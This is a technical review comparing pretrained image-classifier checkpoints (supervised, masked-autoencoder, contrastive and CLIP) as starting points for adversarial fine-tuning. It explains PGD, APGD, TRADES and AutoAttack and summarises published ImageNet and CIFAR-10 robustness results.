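# Choosing a pretrained model for adversarial fine-tuning: supervised, masked-autoencoder, contrastive and CLIP checkpoints compared

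## Adversarial fine-tuning and the four kinds of pretraining

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a pretrained image classifier on images that an attack algorithm has altered to make the classifier fail. The goal is robustness, which means the classifier still gives the right answer when someone makes small malicious changes to its input. Training starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that has already learned from a large image collection. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used public checkpoints are standard, meaning they were pretrained without attacked images, and that robust checkpoints are costly and less common.

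Standard checkpoints are pretrained with one of four kinds of objective: supervised classification, reconstructing hidden image patches, contrastive or self-distillation learning, or matching images with text. Standard pretraining usually gives adversarial training a better starting point than random weights do, so the practical question is which of the four kinds to choose.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

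An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one, often so close that a person sees no difference, and that the model nevertheless misclassifies. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f a classifier with weights θ, and L a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on unmodified images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

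$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the permitted perturbations δ for the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss in this worst case. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the constraint lets each colour channel of each pixel change by at most ε. Channel values in a common image file run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

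If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation can change the model's answer. But nobody can compute this loss exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues instead started a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their evidence came from small datasets and was not a proof, which is one reason tests of robust models later became more elaborate.

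### PGD and APGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the inner maximum. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Each iteration runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, positive or negative. Each pixel value then moves by the step size α in that direction. Finally, the projection Π brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

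For a pixel channel with brightness 100 and ε = 4/255, the permitted range is 96 to 104. The step size in this example is 3/255.

- **Step 1.** The gradient at this channel is +0.02. Its sign is plus, and the value rises to 103, inside the range.
- **Step 2.** The attack recomputes the gradient on the altered image and gets +0.005. The sign is again plus, and the value rises to 106. That is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 104.

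The second gradient was four times smaller than the first, but the step was the same size because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. If the second gradient had been negative, the value would have gone back to 100. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack with α = ε, would also have reached 104 here. It is weaker on a full image because changing thousands of other pixels changes the gradient, and the one-step method does not recompute it.

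PGD's fixed step size is a weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the result depends heavily on α and that the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running many steps does not by itself make an attack strong. They proposed APGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous update. At set iterations (22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, for a budget of 100), it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving the step, it restarts from the best point found so far. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 robust models.

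### Classic adversarial training and TRADES

Once an attack has produced a perturbed image x′, the training loss determines what the model learns from it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained models, compares the two most common losses. Classic adversarial training minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image alone:

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

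TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, uses both versions of the image:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the model when its prediction on the attacked image differs from its prediction on the clean one. The label y appears only in the first, clean term, which ties predictions on clean images to their labels. Without that term, a model that gave every image the same answer would have zero loss, because its predictions would never change under attack. Classic adversarial training has no clean term.

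The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared β values of 0.1 and 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, keeping everything else about the model the same. At the higher value, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Two checkpoints trained with TRADES at different values of β are therefore hard to compare on either accuracy alone.

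The two losses can also differ in the attack used to find x′. The original TRADES attack maximizes the difference between the predictions on x′ and on the clean input, whereas classic adversarial training maximizes the cross-entropy between the prediction on x′ and the label. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses ten-step APGD on cross-entropy for both.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

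Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a specified type and size. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by missing perturbations that would make the model misclassify an image.

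AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein, addresses this with four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. The first is APGD on cross-entropy. The second is APGD on a loss built from differences between class scores, which steers the image towards particular wrong classes. This second loss is included because cross-entropy gradients can round to zero when a model is extremely confident, and a gradient-based attack then fails even if the model is fragile. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right, the first attack causes errors on 35 of those, and the other three cause errors on 5 more, its robust accuracy is 40%.

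Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on a standard selection of 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For experiments that require many evaluations, it uses an APGD test that takes less compute and gives results within one or two points of full AutoAttack.

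### Backbones, heads and architectures

A classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, usually a single linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. Fine-tuning for a new task keeps the backbone, discards any existing head, and attaches a new one with one output per class. Full fine-tuning then trains both parts together.

Three backbone architectures recur in the experiments. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and feeds them as a sequence to a Transformer, where every patch can exchange information with every other. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network modernised to compete with Transformers. *Swin Transformer* (2021) describes a hierarchical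 Transformer that limits attention to local windows and shifts them so that information can pass between windows. The letter after a model's name gives its size. ViT-S is small, ViT-B ("Base") has 86 million parameters and ViT-L ("Large") has 307 million.

### What each kind of pretraining optimises

#### Supervised classification

A supervised checkpoint comes from training on labelled images with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct class:

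$$L_{\mathrm{sup}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The labels usually come from ImageNet. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, give the full collection as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. It is called ImageNet-21K or, in some papers, ImageNet-22K. ImageNet-1K is a subset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. The larger set is messier. Each image has one label, but the labels vary in how specific they are, so one photograph of a chair may be labeled "chair" and another "furniture".

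Supervised pretraining produces a working classification head and features that separate the training classes. If adversarial training also uses ImageNet-1K, the model can keep this head and starts as a good classifier that lacks robustness. Any other set of classes requires a new head.

#### Masked-image reconstruction

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns without labels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75% of an image's patches, pass the visible quarter through the encoder, and let a small decoder fill in the rest. The loss is the mean squared error between the original pixels x and the reconstructed pixels x̂, over the set M of hidden patches:

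$$L_{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2$$

The high masking ratio matters because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If only a few patches were missing, a model could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, and learn little about objects. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder, which has no class head, becomes the backbone.

MAE features are closer to pixels than to categories, and they need tuning before they classify well. He et al. measured 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with the ViT-L backbone frozen and only a linear head trained. Tuning the last Transformer block as well raised accuracy to 81.0%, and tuning the whole model raised it to 84.9%. MoCo v3, a contrastive model, did better than MAE with a frozen backbone but worse when one or more blocks were tuned. Frozen-feature accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how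 well a masked autoencoder will do after full fine-tuning, at least on clean images.

#### Contrastive learning and self-distillation

Contrastive learning also works without labels, but compares whole images. SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two altered views of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. It then trains the model to pick out the matching view among all the others in the batch. For a matching pair of views i and j, with feature vectors z, the loss is

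$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on close competitors. The loss falls when the two views of one image have similar features and other images have dissimilar ones. The choice of alterations decides what the features ignore. Chen and colleagues suspected that with cropping alone a model could match views by their colour histograms, and adding colour distortion improved the features greatly.

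DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, does away with the non-matching images. A student network sees one view x′ and learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network on another view x of the same image:

$$L_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} P_t^{(k)}(x)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(x')$$

Here P_t and P_s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities over k output dimensions that have no predefined meaning. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the teacher is not trained separately. The teacher receives only large crops while the student also receives small ones, which trains the student to infer the whole from a part. To keep both networks from satisfying the loss by giving every image the same output, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpens its distribution. *Two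 Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains that DINOv2, DINO's successor, adds a second loss on masked patches, in which the student matches the teacher's features rather than the pixels. DINOv2 therefore combines view matching with a form of masked prediction.

Both methods discard the small projection network used to compute the loss, leaving a backbone with no class head. The features are more semantic than MAE's. Caron and colleagues classified ImageNet images by a vote among the nearest training images, with no tuning, and reached 74.5% with features from a DINO ViT-S, against 79.8% with supervised features. DINO's attention also follows the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap with true object masks of 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised ViT.

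#### Image-text matching

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. In each batch of N captioned images it computes a scaled similarity s for all N × N combinations and applies cross-entropy in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image:

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right)$$

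In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of N = 32,768. The objective is contrastive, but it pairs each image with its caption instead of another view of the image, so the features align with language.

CLIP has no fixed class head, but it can classify images without further training. Its text encoder turns the name or description of each class into a vector, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This zero-shot classifier matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Fine-tuning that starts with a new random head discards the zero-shot classifier and keeps only the image features.

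None of the four pretraining objectives includes adversarial examples. Masking, cropping and colour distortion alter the input at random, whereas PGD searches for the change that increases the model's loss most. Only experiments can show which features survive adversarial fine-tuning best, because this can't be inferred from the pretraining losses alone.

### Three measures for comparing checkpoints

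The final clean and robust accuracies are the most direct measure. Both are needed because training can raise one while lowering the other, and they can be interpreted only if the attack and ε are also given.

Adversarial fine-tuning runs all the attack steps before each weight update, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten steps, robust fine-tuning takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. A checkpoint that reaches a given accuracy in 5 epochs (passes through the training data) may therefore be preferable to one that reaches slightly higher accuracy after 50.

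The remaining measure is how much of a checkpoint's original advantage survives adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tune the same checkpoint once without attacks (ε = 0) and once with them, then compare the clean accuracies. They call a large drop suboptimal transfer. With a ViT and a Swin backbone on five small datasets, even ε = 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by up to 14%, and at 4/255 the smallest loss was 10%. Such losses can reverse a ranking. If checkpoint A reaches 90% in ordinary fine-tuning and 60% in adversarial fine-tuning, while checkpoint B reaches 85% and 70%, choosing by ordinary accuracy would favor A even though B is more accurate after adversarial fine-tuning.

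### Why a ranking of checkpoints is not a ranking of objectives

Published checkpoints differ in much more than their objective, and several of the other differences are known to move robust accuracy by several points.

Besides the pretraining method, the most obvious difference between these checkpoints is architecture. MAE and DINO checkpoints are mostly ViTs, whereas supervised ones exist for nearly every design, including ConvNeXt and Swin. Even small architectural changes can affect robustness. When Singh and colleagues replaced only the stem of a ViT-S (the first layer, which turns pixels into patches) with a few convolutions, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 44.0% to 48.1% under their longest training recipe.

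Pretraining data varies even more. CLIP's 400 million pairs outnumber the images of ImageNet-1K by more than 300 to one, so an advantage of CLIP over a supervised ImageNet-1K model could come from the captions or from the amount of data. The effect of data also depends on the architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a supervised ViT-L did worse than the smaller ViT-B when both were pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone, and that the larger models showed their full benefit only with a private collection of 303 million images. Some checkpoints distributed under the name CLIP have also had supervised training on ImageNet after the image-text stage, which the name doesn't indicate.

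Studies also differ in the loss, value of β, number of attack steps, augmentation and number of epochs they use for adversarial training. In Singh et al.'s experiments, heavy augmentation raised the robust accuracy of a pretrained ConvNeXt-T (the "Tiny" size) from 41.6% to 46.5%, but that of a pretrained ViT-S only from 39.1% to 39.2%. Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs then added 4.8 points for the ViT-S and 2.1 for the ConvNeXt-T. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends on how long they are trained.

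The effect of tuning is harder for readers to detect. Caron and colleagues found that the accuracy of fine-tuned models varied widely with the learning rate, so a comparison that uses one learning rate for all checkpoints partly measures which ones that rate suits. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is fairer because it tunes the settings for each configuration and allows separate learning rates for the backbone and head. However, 26 of its 40 checkpoints are standard supervised ones, while four come from image-only self-supervision and three from image-text training, which gives supervised pretraining more chances to produce the best result.

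He and colleagues come closest to comparing objectives alone, though their results are for ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks. For a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1K images, they list accuracies of 82.3% from random weights, 82.8% from DINO, 83.2% from MoCo v3 and 83.6% from MAE. With architecture and data held fixed, the three pretrained models are within 0.8 points of each other, a much smaller difference than Singh and colleagues gained from a new stem.

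## Supervised ImageNet weights against random weights

Supervised ImageNet weights are the baseline for every other kind of pretraining, since they exist for nearly all architectures and are free to download. Two experiments measured how much they improve on random weights in adversarial training. One, from October 2022, used small datasets with ten classes, and the other, from March 2023, used ImageNet itself. The pretrained weights gave clearly better results in both. However, neither experiment trained the randomly initialized models for longer or with a separate recipe, and other work from the same period suggests that both matter.

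### CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet-1K. They ran 40 epochs of classic adversarial training with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, twice the usual ε for ImageNet. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with random cropping and horizontal flipping as the only augmentations. Because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, they reduced the ViT's patches from 16 by 16 pixels to 4 by 4.

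ViT-B trained from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which means it was underfitting rather than overfitting. Starting from supervised ImageNet-1K weights, the same network fitted the training data better, and robust accuracy rose by about 20 points. Under AutoAttack, pretraining added about 16 points on average, and weights from the larger ImageNet-21K did no better than those from ImageNet-1K. Results on Imagenette were similar.

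Part of this gain probably comes from additional data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the pretrained model was also trained on 1.2 million from ImageNet. The pretraining data overlaps more directly with Imagenette, whose ten classes the checkpoint has already been trained to recognise. Testing on pretraining images would be a worse problem, which Mo and colleagues avoided by using an older release of Imagenette. The newer release reshuffles the images, so its validation set contains some that were used in pretraining.

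Pretrained ViTs also needed gradient clipping to train. Without it, the gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-S (a ViT-S with a different ordinary training recipe) exploded at the start of training, and both models ended at 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Clipping shortens any gradient above a set length without changing its direction. With a maximum length of 1, ViT-B reached 85.5% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 91.4% and 64.2% on Imagenette.

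Other architectures depended much less on clipping. Swin-B trained without it, and adding it raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Imagenette. For a pretrained ResNet-50, clipping changed robust accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Imagenette. But Swin-B's accuracy fell to 10% when Mo and colleagues replaced SGD with AdamW, the usual optimiser for Transformers, and kept a stepwise learning-rate schedule.

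### ImageNet-1K in both stages

Singh and colleagues used ImageNet-1K for both ordinary pretraining and adversarial training, so the pretrained models saw no images that the randomly initialised ones did not. Both groups then had 50 epochs of classic adversarial training at ε = 4/255, with two-step APGD and random cropping as the only augmentation. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent.

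| Architecture | Random weights, clean / robust | Supervised weights, clean / robust | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 5.4 / 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 7.5 / 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 7.4 / 8.3 |
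| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 5.3 / 7.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 8.4 / 9.9 |

Pretraining raised both clean and robust accuracy in all six cases. Robust accuracy rose more for the isotropic designs, which process the image at one resolution throughout, than for the ordinary ConvNeXt, which reduces the resolution in stages. Isotropic networks, including ViTs, are known to be harder to train, so good initial weights may matter more for them.

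The largest gain, 9.9 points, was for the ViT-S with a convolutional stem. No public checkpoints existed for models with this stem, so Singh and colleagues took the published weights for the rest of the network, initialised the stem randomly, and trained the whole model on ordinary images for another 100 epochs. These models therefore had more ordinary training than the plain ones, though their clean accuracy before adversarial training was half a point to a point lower. The stem added 2.6 points of robust accuracy from random weights and 5.2 from pretrained weights, and the extra epochs may still account for some of that difference.

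Pretraining had a less consistent effect on accuracy under attacks that were not used in training. Singh and colleagues also tested ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under these attacks from 28.9% to 42.4% but lowered ViT-S's from 35.5% to 34.5%, so ViT-S benefited only under the kind of attack used in training.

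These results are also the baseline for judging the other objectives. Under this recipe, a masked-autoencoder or contrastive checkpoint could beat random weights by five points or more and still be no better than an ordinary supervised one.

### Why a start without robustness helps

The supervised checkpoints had essentially no robustness before adversarial fine-tuning. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) measured 82.6% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 for a ViT-B trained on ordinary ImageNet images. Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to optimisation. They think starting with low loss on clean images helps considerably early in adversarial training, when a run from random weights can fail completely.

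A linear classifier with two classes shows why the first stages are difficult. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score wᵀx from the weights w and the image x. The strongest ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, and the logistic loss becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)}\right) = \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)$$

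where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If all weights are zero, every image gets the same score and the loss is log 2. Other weights do better on this image only if y wᵀx is greater than ε‖w‖₁. But wᵀx can never exceed ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of x. Once ε is as large as that entry, no choice of weights can beat zero, and the best classifier is one that ignores its input.

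Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers with more classes. They also showed that, as ε grows, more directions away from zero offer no improvement over a constant classifier. The proof does not apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. However, the usual random initialisations place a deep network's weights close to zero, and the same difficulty appeared in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. With larger perturbations, training took longer to leave the poor region around the random start, and some runs ended with a constant classifier.

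A related difficulty concerns the gradients used to update the weights. Write L_ε for the average loss under attack. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues bounded how much its gradient can differ between two sets of weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training the second term remains even when the two sets of weights are very close. A tiny change in the weights can make a different perturbation the most harmful one, and the gradient then jumps. This makes each gradient a less reliable guide to the next update, and the problem gets worse as ε grows.

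Pretraining probably helps because some of the learned features remain informative under attack. Adversarial training can give these features more weight and suppress the fragile ones, whereas a random network has to discover useful features while the attack obscures them. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A pretrained network also starts far from the constant classifier, with features that already separate the classes, but this can't be the whole explanation. A standard checkpoint has 0% robust accuracy and makes confident predictions, so it may begin adversarial training with a higher loss on attacked images than a random network does.

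Experiments that make the early task easier in other ways give the optimisation account some support. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training at a large ε failed to reduce the adversarial loss enough from random weights, even on the training data, but succeeded from weights adversarially trained at a smaller ε. Ordinary pretraining can be seen as the extreme case where the smaller ε is zero, though the starting weights in that study already had some robustness.

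Mo and colleagues found that the early stage of training can still be difficult with ImageNet weights. They weakened the attack at the start of training by randomly removing the perturbation from some patches and blocking some of the gradients the attack uses, then restored it to full strength over 5 to 20 epochs. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%. But ConViT-B, a ViT variant with a mild built-in preference for nearby patches, went from 34.2% to 49.3%, a gain almost as large as pretraining had given the ViTs.

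### Heavy augmentation

Good initial weights also allow training with heavy augmentation, which makes the images harder to classify. The augmentation here combines MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another; RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation; and Random Erasing, which covers part of the image. Ordinary training of modern networks relies on these methods, but in adversarial training the model has to learn from images altered by both the augmentation and the attack.

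Adversarial training with heavy augmentation often fails from random weights. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt that way, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that ConvNeXt-T collapsed to 0.08% accuracy on ImageNet, about chance level for 1,000 classes. The supervised checkpoints that Singh and colleagues used for these small models had already been trained on heavily augmented images, so fine-tuning added only the attack. Starting from these checkpoints, heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch. Pretraining and heavy augmentation together raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 9.4 points over training from random weights with random cropping, and slightly more than half of that gain came from the augmentation.

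Heavy augmentation does not always help a pretrained model, and it can work with random weights. ViT-S gained almost nothing from it in a 50-epoch run, even with pretrained weights. For a pretrained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp improved robust accuracy while RandAugment reduced it. Rebuffi and colleagues successfully trained a ViT-B from random weights with heavy augmentation. To explain this result, Singh and colleagues point to the larger model and the longer run of 300 epochs, which allowed the learning rate to rise more slowly at the start.

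### Robust transformers trained from scratch

Mo and colleagues concluded from their experiments that pretraining is "necessary" for adversarial training of ViTs, which they softened elsewhere to "almost necessary". Debenedetti and colleagues had published a counterexample a month earlier. They trained several architectures on ImageNet-1K from random weights for 110 epochs, using a one-step attack and three changes to the standard Transformer recipe:

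- **Perturbation size.** ε rose linearly from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs.
- **Augmentation.** They kept only random resizing and cropping, horizontal flips and colour jitter.
- **Weight decay.** They raised this penalty on large weights from 0.05 to 0.5.

XCiT-S12, a Transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, had a robust accuracy of 28.7% under AutoAttack before the changes. Adding them one at a time raised it to 29.4% after the gradual rise in ε, 38.8% after lighter augmentation and 41.8% after stronger weight decay, with clean accuracy at 72.3%. Lighter augmentation contributed most of the improvement, which is consistent with the trouble that models trained from random weights have with heavily augmented images.

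The recipe also lets us check how much of the advantage found by Singh and colleagues depended on how they trained the models that started from random weights. Both groups trained ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-S architecture and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The next table combines their results, again with clean accuracy before robust accuracy. Its second column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training image during adversarial training, a rough measure of compute.

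| Start and recipe | Passes per image | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, basic recipe, 50 epochs (Singh and colleagues) | 150 | 61.5 / 31.8 | 64.0 / 37.1 |
| Random, light recipe, 110 epochs (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 220 | 66.8 / 37.9 | 71.6 / 44.4 |
| Supervised, basic recipe, 50 epochs (Singh and colleagues) | 150 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 |
| Supervised, heavy augmentation, 50 epochs (Singh and colleagues) | 150 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 71.0 / 46.5 |
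| Supervised, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs (Singh and colleagues) | 900 | 69.2 / 44.0 | 72.4 / 48.6 |

ViT-S trained from random weights trailed the pretrained version by 7.3 points of robust accuracy. A tuned recipe and about 50% more epochs closed 6.1 points of that gap and all of the gap in clean accuracy. With the basic recipe, ConvNeXt-T scored 2.8 points higher from random weights than from pretrained weights. The pretrained version led only with heavy augmentation, by 2.1 points.

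The comparison is not exact because the two groups used different attacks and weight decay in training. Debenedetti and colleagues also chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test set under a one-step attack, which may slightly inflate their figures. Singh and colleagues used separate validation images to choose theirs. Still, the differences are small enough to show that transformers can become robust on ImageNet without pretraining.

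On a small dataset, CIFAR-10, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 from random weights for 300 epochs and reached 39.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Adding synthetic images raised this to 47.9%, and starting from ImageNet weights raised it to 56.1%, so more data alone closed about half of the gap. The ImageNet weights came from adversarial pretraining, so the result doesn't show what a standard checkpoint would give. But it agrees with Mo and colleagues' conclusion that random weights are a poor choice when the target dataset is small.

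### Longer runs from random weights

On ImageNet, a model that starts from random weights can catch up with one that starts from supervised weights if it gets enough adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random weights for 300 epochs with a two-step attack. It reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 54.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with a further attack. Singh and colleagues list the same model at 76.6% and 53.5% on the standard 5,000 test images. Their own ViT-B, which started from supervised weights and trained for only 50 epochs, reached 73.3% and 50.0%. The model that started from random weights was 3.5 points ahead in robust accuracy, after six times as many epochs of adversarial training.

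Pretrained models can also benefit from longer training, at least on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues doubled training to 80 epochs on the small datasets, which did not improve their pretrained ViT-B and Swin-B and may have harmed them. But on ImageNet, Singh and colleagues gained several points for ViT-S by training for 300 epochs instead of 50. Training only the randomly initialized model for longer would therefore exaggerate how much of the gap disappears.

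The closest comparison of two long runs is again between ViT-B models. With supervised weights, a convolutional stem and 250 epochs, Singh and colleagues reached 76.3% clean and 54.7% robust accuracy, the latter 1.2 points higher than Rebuffi and colleagues' model. In Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs, the stem alone was associated with a 2.6-point improvement in ViT-B. The stem could therefore account for the whole 1.2-point difference, and supervised pretraining may add little to the final robustness of a large ViT that trains this long. Training the same ViT-B for 300 epochs from both supervised and random weights would settle the question, but neither group did this.

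## Masked autoencoders against supervised weights on ImageNet

A masked autoencoder can learn from the same ImageNet-1K photographs as a supervised model, but without the labels. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two as starting points for adversarial fine-tuning of a ViT-S. The masked autoencoder scored 2.9 points higher in clean accuracy and 1.9 points higher in robust accuracy. No other experiment comes closer to a controlled test of these two objectives on ImageNet, although each result comes from a single run with a weak training attack.

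After ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that MAE models were much easier to attack than supervised ones (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*). Both findings can be true, because ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning can use the same features very differently.

### The ViT-S ablation

The comparison is part of an ablation, a series of runs that changes one component at a time. The ablation's main purpose was to test MIMIR, a version of MAE that adds attacked images to pretraining. Each run in the table below trained a ViT-S on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs with one-step PGD at ε = 4/255. The supervised weights came from timm, a public library of image models. Xu and colleagues pretrained the masked autoencoders for 800 epochs, then replaced the decoder with a new classification layer. Robust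 accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Starting weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Supervised | 67.04 | 33.70 |
| MAE | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MAE with attacked images | 68.24 | 19.32 |
| MIMIR | 71.02 | 37.22 |

Supervised weights improved on random ones by 1.0 point in clean accuracy and 2.3 points in robust accuracy. MAE weights improved on them by 4.0 and 4.2 points, even though the masked autoencoder started without a trained classification layer.

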